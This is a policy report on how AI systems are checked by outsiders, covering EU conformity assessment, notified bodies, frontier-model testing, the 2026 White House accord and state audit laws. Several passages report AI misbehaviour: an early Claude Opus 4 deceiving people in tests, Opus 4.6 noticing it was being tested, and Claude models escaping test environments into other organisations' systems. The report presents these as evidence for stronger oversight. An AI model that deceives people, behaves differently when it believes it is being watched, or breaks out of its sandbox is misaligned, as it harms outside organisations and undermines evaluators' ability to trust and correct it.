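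## The European Union: declared accuracy and conformity assessment

No law requires a vendor to get AIUC-1 or ISO/IEC 42001 certification. But the EU's 2024 AI Act will require makers of "high-risk" AI systems to show that their products meet legal requirements before selling them, a procedure called conformity assessment. High-risk systems include AI for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. The first of these rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027.

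### A declared figure without a minimum

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk AI system to declare the system's accuracy, and how that accuracy was measured, in the instructions for use. The accuracy must be "appropriate" and consistent over the product's life, but the Act sets no minimum. The European Commission is supposed to encourage the development of benchmarks. Until those exist, makers largely choose their own measures. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also identify legal shortcomings in the article's rules on how well a system must withstand errors and attacks.

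Hiring software can have a high declared accuracy and still miss good candidates, just as Epic's alert could have a high overall accuracy despite the sepsis cases it missed. If recruiters interviewed 100 of 1,000 past applicants, software that rejected everyone would still match their decisions 90% of the time. Article 15 calls for "relevant" measures, so an authority could object to such a figure, but only if it noticed the problem.

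Customers get the declared accuracy in the product's instructions. For most of the listed uses, the European Commission's *Annex VIII* also requires makers to upload those instructions to an EU database, where job applicants and rival companies can read them. The European Commission's *Article 49* makes an exception for police, migration, asylum and border systems, which go in a non-public section and whose makers don't have to upload instructions. Someone whom police misidentify through face recognition therefore can't look up the software's declared accuracy in the database.

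### Hiring software: the maker checks itself

Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, a law firm's copy of the legal text, sets out the procedure for self-assessment. The maker of the hiring software first verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then checks its technical documentation against the rules on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight. Finally, it confirms that its development process and its plan for monitoring the product after sale match the documentation. If all three checks succeed, the maker signs a declaration of conformity and can sell the software.

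In ISO/IEC terms, the declared accuracy figure is a seller's declaration, and nobody outside the company has to repeat the test. New York's law at least requires an independent auditor, but the EU puts the main duty on the vendor, which has the data, rather than the employer.

National authorities can ask for the documentation later. The maximum fine for breaking the rules on high-risk systems is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. A fine of that size could deter a false declaration if authorities check enough products, but New York's weak enforcement of its hiring law suggests they may not.

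A maker can also decide that its system isn't high-risk even though its use is listed, for example because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. This resembles the New York exemption for tools that don't "substantially assist" a decision. The EU exemption is stricter because it doesn't cover systems that profile people, and the maker must register the exempt system and name the condition it relies on. Makers would also have had to summarise their reasons in the database, but the EU dropped that requirement in 2026. Authorities can still ask to see the full assessment.

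### A medical device: an outsider checks the file

To sell a sepsis alert like Epic's in Europe, a company would probably need to have it assessed by a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. EU medical device law generally requires this for software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which amended the AI Act, makes the AI requirements part of the same assessment.

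Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body starts by examining the maker's quality management system and technical documentation, and where relevant it gets full access to the training and test data. It can ask for more evidence or further tests. If the maker's own tests don't satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself. It may examine the trained model only if every other reasonable way of checking has proved insufficient. After approval, it audits the maker periodically and may test the product again.

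For the sepsis alert, the notified body might see that the maker had tested the software only at hospitals whose records it had also used for training. It could then ask for results from another hospital, which might produce a figure like Michigan's before the product went on sale. But if the notified body is satisfied with the maker's tests, it doesn't have to run the software.

The check on medical devices is much stronger than the one on hiring software, but the AI Act does less to make the result public. The Act's database covers the listed uses but not medical devices. Device law requires manufacturers to post safety and performance information for users on their website if they have one, so a hospital comparing sepsis alerts would have to look up each product separately.

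### How few systems need an outsider

| Type of system | Who assesses it | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as face recognition | A notified body, or the maker if it fully applies the official technical standards | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| The other seven listed areas, including hiring, credit scoring and education | The maker | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
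| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Depends on the law for that product | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Biometrics is the only one of the Act's eight listed areas where a maker may have to use a notified body. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, the maker can avoid this by fully applying "harmonised standards", technical rules that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. If no such standards exist, it must use a notified body. The number of outside assessments may therefore fall once the standards are finished. If police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public authority takes the notified body's place.

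The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas. It must first consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies.

A maker that needs a notified body normally chooses and pays it, as factories in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors. The maker must declare that it hasn't applied to another notified body, which stops it from applying to several at once and choosing the easiest. But it can still pick one with a reputation for leniency.

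The Omnibus introduced a different arrangement for AI built on the maker's own general-purpose model and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the Commission is responsible for the assessment and entrusts it to a notified body. The maker pays, but the notified body acts for the Commission, which is closer to the new system in Gujarat. The EU arrangement will cover few products, though, because the rule for makers' own models excludes medical devices and other regulated products.

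### Six days before the deadline

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started. The EU said it delayed those rules mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities meant to supervise the system were behind schedule.

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers updated in October 2026, records that the standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard in October 2026 and were still developing the rest. It covers quality management, which is how a maker organises its work, but not how to measure accuracy.

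Certifiers have also had to wait to become notified bodies under the Act. DEKRA (2026), a German testing company, announced in March that it was the first certifier accredited for biometric AI under the Act. Accreditation is a step towards becoming a notified body, but a member state still has to designate the company. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states were late in appointing the authorities that make these designations for medical devices. The Commission lists designated bodies in a public register.

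To ease the shortage, the Omnibus lets notified bodies for products such as medical devices assess AI under their existing designation, if the authorities have checked that they are competent. These bodies must apply for a new designation by 27 January 2028. According to the law's introductory text, this temporary power lasts only until then. If so, it would expire about six months before the AI rules for medical devices begin, when makers will need it most.

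Products already on sale when the rules start are exempt until their maker significantly changes the design. The maker of hiring software first sold in November 2027 could keep selling new copies without declaring an accuracy figure. AI products change often, so many will lose the exemption, but the exemption gives makers a reason to describe their changes as minor. Makers of high-risk systems for public authorities have to comply by August 2030, whether or not they change the design.

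### Who wanted the delay

In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act's main obligations for two years. They complained of unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex rules. The Omnibus delayed the obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months for the listed uses and 12 months for regulated products.

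The missing standards are a good reason to delay rules that makers can't interpret without them, such as the requirement that a system be "as resilient as possible" to errors. They are a weaker reason to delay the requirement to declare accuracy, because a company that has tested its hiring software can state the result and describe the test before an official method exists. The EU could have kept the original date for that requirement, but it postponed all of Article 15.

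Certifiers have more to gain from an early start, since they earn fees from assessments. DEKRA presented its accreditation as a way to help manufacturers bring compliant products to market. TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG*, a statement by the association of large German testing companies, welcomed Germany's plan to put AI supervision mainly under one agency and called for capable authorities to be set up quickly. The association's support doesn't show that the assessments will be good. Companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could reuse some of their procedures, but the certificate doesn't create a legal presumption that they comply with the Act.

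### What happened with medical devices

The EU has relied on notified bodies for medical devices since the 1990s. One of them, TÜV Rheinland, certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. In March 2010, French inspectors discovered that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. About 300,000 women in 65 countries had received the company's implants. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted that staff had hidden the evidence from auditors, and a court sentenced him to four years in prison in 2013.

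TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, and announced every visit in advance. It did not examine the implants or the business records, which could have shown that PIP was buying too little medical gel for the number of implants it made. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to examine devices, check business records or make surprise visits, although they had to act if there were signs that a device might not comply. National courts have disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was negligent.

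An AI company could deceive a notified body in a similar way by giving it a better model than customers get. The notified body could catch this by testing the product without warning through an ordinary customer's account. Since PIP, the EU has required surprise audits of medical device makers at least once every five years, and this will also apply to makers of AI medical devices. The AI Act's own procedure, which biometric systems follow, requires periodic audits but doesn't say any must be unannounced.

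Stricter supervision of notified bodies slowed certification. The medical device regulation of 2017, partly a response to PIP, required notified bodies to apply for designation again under tougher rules. By January 2023, only 36 had succeeded. Manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications for new certificates by October 2022, and notified bodies had issued 1,990, or about a quarter. Thousands of older certificates were due to expire by May 2024, so the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk.

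The AI Act could run into the same shortage. Many AI medical devices will need assessment by the notified bodies that are still working through that backlog, and those bodies will have to hire people who can evaluate a model's training data. Most of the listed uses allow self-assessment, which avoids the queue but involves no outside check.

### The code for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. They have applied since August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, written by independent experts, that describes how developers can comply.

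The code's safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate each model for severe risks, such as loss of human control or help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A developer can skip this outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. The developer can also go ahead without outsiders if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody suitable. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

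The second exception is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but a developer could abuse it by offering them too little money or access. The code also asks developers to give some outside evaluators free access to their models after release. The code doesn't require outsiders to measure how often a chatbot gets ordinary facts wrong, so these evaluations wouldn't cover the election errors described earlier.

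By August 2025 more than two dozen companies had signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google signed despite fears that the code could slow AI development in Europe and expose trade secrets. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the rest, particularly the part on copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

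Neither Meta's refusal nor xAI's shows that developers object to outside evaluators as such. Meta's stated reasons were not specifically about outside evaluation, and xAI accepted the chapter that covers it. A company that refuses to sign still has to show the Commission in some other way that it complies with the law. Signing brings a limited advantage, because only harmonised standards create a legal presumption of compliance. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested such standards for general-purpose models.

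The Commission can now demand access to a frontier model and test it, so it doesn't have to rely on the developer's evaluators. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Under the Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office must get "adequate resources", subject to the EU's normal budget process.

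## Frontier developers: from invited testers to hired auditors

The European Commission can now demand access to a frontier model. In the United States, outsiders usually test an unreleased model only if its developer invites them. That began to change in 2026, when six companies promised President Trump they would hire outside auditors, and Illinois passed a law that will require the largest developers to be audited every year. Most of this work concerns catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and little of it measures how often a chatbot gets an ordinary fact wrong.

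### Testing by invitation

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let a small team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, test early versions. The team, which later became the independent organisation METR, checked whether the model could copy itself to other computers, get money and keep running without human help. It found the model ineffective at this. OpenAI's system card noted that the team did not have the final version and could not fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task). The test may therefore have missed abilities that a little training would bring out, and someone who stole the model could do that training.

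Four organisations are now the best-known outside testers.

| Organisation | Type | What it mainly examines |
|---|---|---|
| METR | US non-profit | How long and difficult a task an AI agent can complete alone |
| Apollo Research | British research organisation | Whether a model deceives people in pursuit of a goal |
| AI Security Institute | UK government | Help with weapons and hacking, and how well safeguards hold up |
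| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | US government, part of NIST | Security, hacking and weapons risks |

METR had about three weeks to test early versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini before their release in April 2025. The *Financial Times* reported that month that some testers had only days with OpenAI's newest models, whereas testing of GPT-4 had taken six months. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

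METR's usual measure is a "time horizon", the length of task an agent completes successfully half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For GPT-5, in August 2025, it was about two hours and 17 minutes. For an 80% success rate, it was under half an hour. This is about as close as these tests come to a reliability figure, but a company that wants an agent to succeed 99% of the time would need a much larger set of tasks to estimate the time horizon at that rate.

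OpenAI gave METR unusually good access for the GPT-5 study. METR could read the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI answered a list of questions about how it had developed the model. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. METR disclosed this condition, but readers can't tell whether OpenAI asked for changes.

Developers have sometimes disclosed unfavorable findings from outside testers. In May 2025, Apollo advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it deceived people too often in tests. Anthropic published this advice in its system card and said that later training had largely fixed the problem. CAISI found security weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025, and OpenAI reported that it fixed them within one business day.

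But these are the cases that developers chose to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* explains that outsiders usually get non-public information under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can strongly influence when the work happens, what it covers and whether it is published. By contrast, NIST, the agency that CAISI belongs to, publishes face recognition error rates under each vendor's name.

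In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on early access to advanced AI models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to an advanced model before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (Washington Technology, 2026). Developers can refuse. The order also gives the government no power to approve or block a launch, as *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026) notes.

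### Twelve days with Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. According to the system card, Apollo received an early version on 24 January and another on 26 January, so it had at most 12 days with the model before the release.

Apollo's preliminary tests found no significant evidence of serious misbehaviour. However, the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, so its good behaviour may have been weak evidence of how it would act in ordinary use. Apollo decided that learning more would require substantial further experiments, and it gave no formal assessment. Anthropic reported this in the system card and released the model.

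A customer who heard only that "Apollo tested Opus 4.6" could easily assume the model had passed. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the fuller account, and its own staff had also tested the model at length. But Anthropic was not obliged to wait until Apollo could reach a conclusion.

Short tests can also miss rare behaviour, even if the model behaves the same way in tests as in normal use. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one session out of 10,000. A tester who runs 3,000 sessions has only about a 26% chance of seeing it. If customers run a million similar sessions a day, it will happen about 100 times a day. Testers try to address this by designing situations that make the behaviour more likely, but then they can't easily say how often it would happen in normal use.

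### What developers want from outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, set out developers' view of outside testing in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The report describes practices that the forum's members use or have considered, and it identifies three possible roles for outsiders.

An outsider can check the developer's work by repeating its tests, reviewing their design, or assessing whether the results justify the conclusion. For example, a biologist might ask whether a test of knowledge about viruses shows that a model could help someone make a weapon, or only that it knows a lot of biology. Outsiders can also use their own methods, such as trying to get past a model's safeguards, and can supply expertise or staff that the developer lacks, particularly in classified subjects.

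Repeating a test is most useful when the result is close to a limit. Suppose a developer has decided to add safeguards if its model can complete 50% of a set of dangerous tasks, and the model completes 47 out of 100. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 57%, so the developer can't tell which side of the limit the model is on. The forum recommends repeating tests in such cases. It also reports that when outsiders repeat a test, they often find errors in the original or find that the model is sensitive to small changes in wording.

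The forum's report has several reservations about outside testing:

- Full repetition takes a lot of staff time and computing power.
- Testers may need a nearly identical model and the exact prompts and marking rules, some of which a developer may regard as secret or unsafe to share.
- Few organisations can do the work rigorously and securely.
- There are no technical standards, so testers use different methods and their results are hard to compare.

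The concern about auditors' competence is the most persuasive, and supporters of audits share it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still very hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors intend. An unskilled auditor could approve a dangerous model or delay a safe one.

The forum is less convincing on who decides when outsiders are necessary. It suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for models far from a dangerous level of ability, with more independent testing as they get closer. This saves scarce testers for the riskiest models. But the developer normally uses its own tests to judge how close a model is. If those tests are too hard, a dangerous model will score badly and get only the limited check. The forum lists overly difficult tests among the faults an outside reviewer can find,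 which is a reason to have an outsider review the tests for every frontier model.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* came out five months later, in January 2026. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, used to run policy research at OpenAI and now heads AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. He and more than 40 co-authors propose that auditors examine the whole company, including models it uses internally and never releases. Auditors could interview staff and inspect training processes, records of how the company uses its computers, and minutes of safety decisions.

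The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), ranging from an audit of one system over a limited period to continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

| Level | Access and reliance on the company | What the result can support | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them | Conclusions mainly about a particular system | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
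| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less trust in the company's statements | A broader view of risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Auditors take fewer assumptions for granted | Greater confidence about systems, staff procedures and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough access to detect serious deception | Auditors can rule out deception that would change their conclusions | Not yet feasible |

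Suppose a developer claims that a person reviews all code that its unreleased model writes for the company's security systems. At AAL-1, an auditor might read the policy and test the review software. At AAL-2, the auditor might also interview engineers and compare a sample of code changes with the review records. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to show that nobody had altered those records or hidden a second system.

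The levels would help a buyer compare two audits that are both called "independent", and would prevent a short test from passing for a full investigation. If current audits reach AAL-1 at most, the outside assessments that developers advertise today depend heavily on the developers' own honesty.

Brundage and his co-authors answer the forum's concern about secrecy by pointing out that companies in other industries already show confidential information to financial auditors, possible buyers, and security testers who try to break into their systems. An AI developer could let a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on its premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. This should work for documents and interviews, but repeated large-scale tests of a model are harder to arrange because they need the developer's computers.

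Under the proposal, auditors would also choose their own measures instead of checking only those the company prefers. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. A finding would lapse automatically when the facts it depended on changed. People would have to wait before moving between audit firms and developers, and standard terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a favourable auditor.

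Some of the co-authors know auditing well, but they work for organisations that could gain from more audits, including METR, Apollo, the certifier AIUC and the testing company UL Solutions. Most of them contributed to only part of the paper and do not necessarily agree with all of it.

To create demand for audits as well as supply, the paper recommends that governments require audits when they buy AI, with stricter rules for health and defence. It also recommends that they settle quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks, and that they require explicit cover for those risks from frontier developers that sell to government. Developers would then have a commercial reason to let auditors in.

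### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. The text is under 400 words long, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

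- The company monitors its models for risks in areas such as hacking, biology and chemical weapons, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the response.

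Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes these clauses at length. Recent incidents had prompted the concern about models breaking into systems. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar cases (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

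Zuckerberg was the accord's main author. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, summarises reports that Zuckerberg discussed the idea with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner, then circulated a draft before the White House meeting. Huang gathered support among the other guests. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch, but neither company signed.

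These choices don't divide the companies neatly into supporters and opponents of outside evaluation. Meta had refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, which also provides for outside evaluators, while Microsoft and Amazon had signed it. The accord is short and has no penalties, so it gives a company much less to object to than the code did. Microsoft and Amazon may have stayed out of the accord for reasons unrelated to auditors.

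Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it. He also told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. In the accord, the companies accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later.

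Rugaber and colleagues also point out that the companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had already committed to it. The promise of an external auditor adds the most to current practice because it applies to all six companies and is not tied to a single release.

### An auditor by 31 December

The accord had no deadlines until early December, when the companies agreed on some with the government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The table lists the dates given in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

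| What each company has promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A meeting where independent directors check compliance (an aim, not a firm promise) | 31 January 2027 |

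Nobody has set a deadline for finishing the audits. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December and still have no completed audit a year later. The pledges also remain voluntary, so the government could do little more than object.

Another difficulty is that each company will hire its auditor a month before it has to have standards for the auditor to check. If the auditor helps write them, it will later judge its own advice, as AIUC's staff do when they prepare companies for AIUC-1. If the company writes them alone, it can choose standards it already meets. Common standards could solve both problems, and the companies have agreed to meet regularly to establish them, but that will probably take longer than a month.

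Desai, whose firm sells AI audits, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both keep the promise with assessments of very different quality. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" covers both accountants, who may know how to examine controls but not how a model behaves, and AI testing specialists, who may have the opposite weakness.

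Desai's firm would gain from rules that favour established auditors, but the gaps are real. The accord also does not promise a public report. The auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's board, so a hospital or bank that buys the company's models may learn only that an audit took place. The accord allows a company to choose and pay its own auditor, and the experiment in Gujarat showed that this arrangement gives auditors a reason to be lenient.

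### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois went further than any other state when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. California and New York already required large developers to publish how they manage severe risks. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised the Californian law for giving the state no systematic way to check whether companies kept their commitments. The group argued that enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

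Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois act as based largely on the laws of those two states. The act adds a duty to hire an independent third party for a yearly compliance audit, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents this as part of a wider shift from developers' own reports to independent verification.

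The audit requirement covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and starts on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days, according to Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency also receive the results.

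| | Testing by invitation | White House accord | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the outsider | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| What the outsider examines | Whatever the two sides agree | Whether safety controls work as intended | Whether the developer complies with its safety framework |
| Who may do it | Anyone the developer invites | Someone "independent", a term the accord doesn't define | Someone qualified with no financial interest in the developer |
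| What the public sees | Whatever the two sides agree | Nothing promised | A summary and a redacted report |
| When it happens | Often before a release | No completion date | Every year from 2028 |
| Penalty for not doing it | None | None | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

The auditor checks whether a developer followed a framework that the developer wrote. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the subjects the framework must cover, including catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, outside evaluations, and the company's internal use of its models. The developer can still set weak standards within those subjects. Suppose its framework requires two experts to approve any model that could help with biological weapons, but sets a very high threshold for "could help." If two experts approved every model that reached the threshold, the developer complied, even if models below it were dangerous.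 The audit resembles an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in this respect, although the public will be able to read the framework and part of the report.

A ban on financial interests should disqualify an auditor that owns shares in the developer, but it can hardly prohibit the audit fee, since the developer has to hire the auditor. The penalties are also small for companies of this size. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the first fine would be at most $1 million, or 0.2% of that revenue. If a thorough audit cost $2 million, skipping it the first time and paying the fine would be cheaper. The fine alone gives a large developer little reason to comply, though it would probably still do so to protect its reputation and its government contracts.

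### California and Virginia regulate the auditors

California passed two laws on who may carry out AI audits. SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). It requires a state agency to bring together working groups to develop standards and procedures for organisations that verify AI. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and prohibits anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*.

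The two bills started separately, but their sponsors announced in June that they would amend the bills to work together, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026). A California State Assembly analysis, written before AB 1405 passed, counted companies, non-profits and universities as possible auditors and included checks of whether an AI system complies with state law.

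An early version of SB 813 shows why verifiers need to be chosen carefully. Its sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become one of the verifiers the bill would create, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813*. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people suing companies, both opposed that version, which suggests that the objections were not simply about businesses avoiding scrutiny.

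For now, Virginia's HB 797 only directs a state commission to study the licensing of independent AI auditors and to recommend legislation, which lawmakers could consider in early 2027.

The three states address different parts of the problem. Illinois requires audits but relies on developers to find qualified auditors. California regulates auditors, but its law on frontier developers doesn't require them to hire one. California's register could help developers find auditors for Illinois if auditors must show some proof of skill to join it. If they only have to give a name and address, the register will mainly help people complain about bad audits afterwards.

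The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on these bills, compares AI auditors to the large accounting firms, which risk their reputation when they approve a company's accounts. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of Enron, an energy company that had committed fraud. The example only partly supports the argument, because Arthur Andersen approved the accounts despite having a valuable reputation to protect.

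### What developers support and what they resist

OpenAI has endorsed the approach that California, New York and Illinois share as the basis for a national standard, a strategy it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The three laws have nearly identical definitions and enforcement, so a company can comply with all of them more cheaply than with unrelated ones. OpenAI's endorsement may not extend to the audit requirement, which only Illinois has.

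However, OpenAI has included third-party audits in its own plan for a federal law, along with tests for severe risks, comparable public reports, and a condition for selling to the government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that these requirements can't all start at once, because the most important ones depend on steps the plan doesn't spell out. Any audit law would face this practical difficulty, because even if Congress ordered an audit next year, the auditors would still need standards and a way to prove their competence.

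In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not have required outside evaluators to have a licence. It would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would have overridden some state laws. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that safety advocates considered Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

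One reason not to require a licence yet is that so few people can do the work that a slow licensing process could leave developers with nobody to hire. But without a licence or a register, a developer could hire an auditor as undemanding as the ones Delve's critics described. If a federal law overrode the Illinois audit requirement before a comparable one was in place, developers would face less outside checking than they do under the state laws.

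In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Evaluators inside a laboratory could see how it uses unreleased models and talk to staff over months, which would come closer to AAL-2 than a two-week test does. A compulsory wait would also give testers time that Apollo did not have with Opus 4.6.

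David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called this plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. The charge is plausible for audits, because a company with billions in revenue can pay for one more easily than a start-up can. Desai also worries about costs that smaller firms can't afford. Illinois dealt with this by exempting developers below $500 million in revenue, and a federal law could do the same.

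On this evidence, the leading developers accept outside auditors in principle, and some want the law to require them. They differ more over who may qualify as an auditor, how much power the government should have to act on the findings, and whether states may set their own rules. A company can support a strict law that it doesn't expect Congress to pass, so these proposals are limited evidence of what developers will accept. Their contracts with the auditors they hire this winter should be better evidence, if they publish the terms.

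### Catastrophes and everyday errors

A hospital that reads one of these audits will probably learn little about AI note-takers. The White House accord lists hacking and biological and chemical threats, the Illinois framework concerns catastrophic risk, and the Frontier Model Forum's report expressly leaves out general tests of model performance. An auditor could confirm that a model refuses to help with nerve gas even if the same model records the wrong drug in one note out of 50.

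Auditors have good reasons to start with catastrophic risks. Expert testers are scarce, and they may do more good on risks that buyers can't check. A wrong drug in a patient's notes can be fatal, but a doctor has a chance to catch it, and the hospital can test the software on its own consultations. No customer can test whether a model can help with biological weapons, and one failure could harm people who never bought anything from the developer.

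*Frontier AI Auditing* defines the auditors' task more broadly. The risks it lists include unintended behaviour, such as giving false medical information or writing faulty code. Auditors would also verify a company's claims about safety. A developer's published figure for a model's false statements could count as such a claim, at least if the developer markets the model to hospitals.

Checking that figure would add little to the cost of an audit. The developer already has the questions, answers and marks. An auditor with access to them could re-mark a random sample of 500 answers, confirm which version of the model produced them, and find out whether the developer had left out results from other tests. At five minutes an answer, the marking would take about 42 hours.
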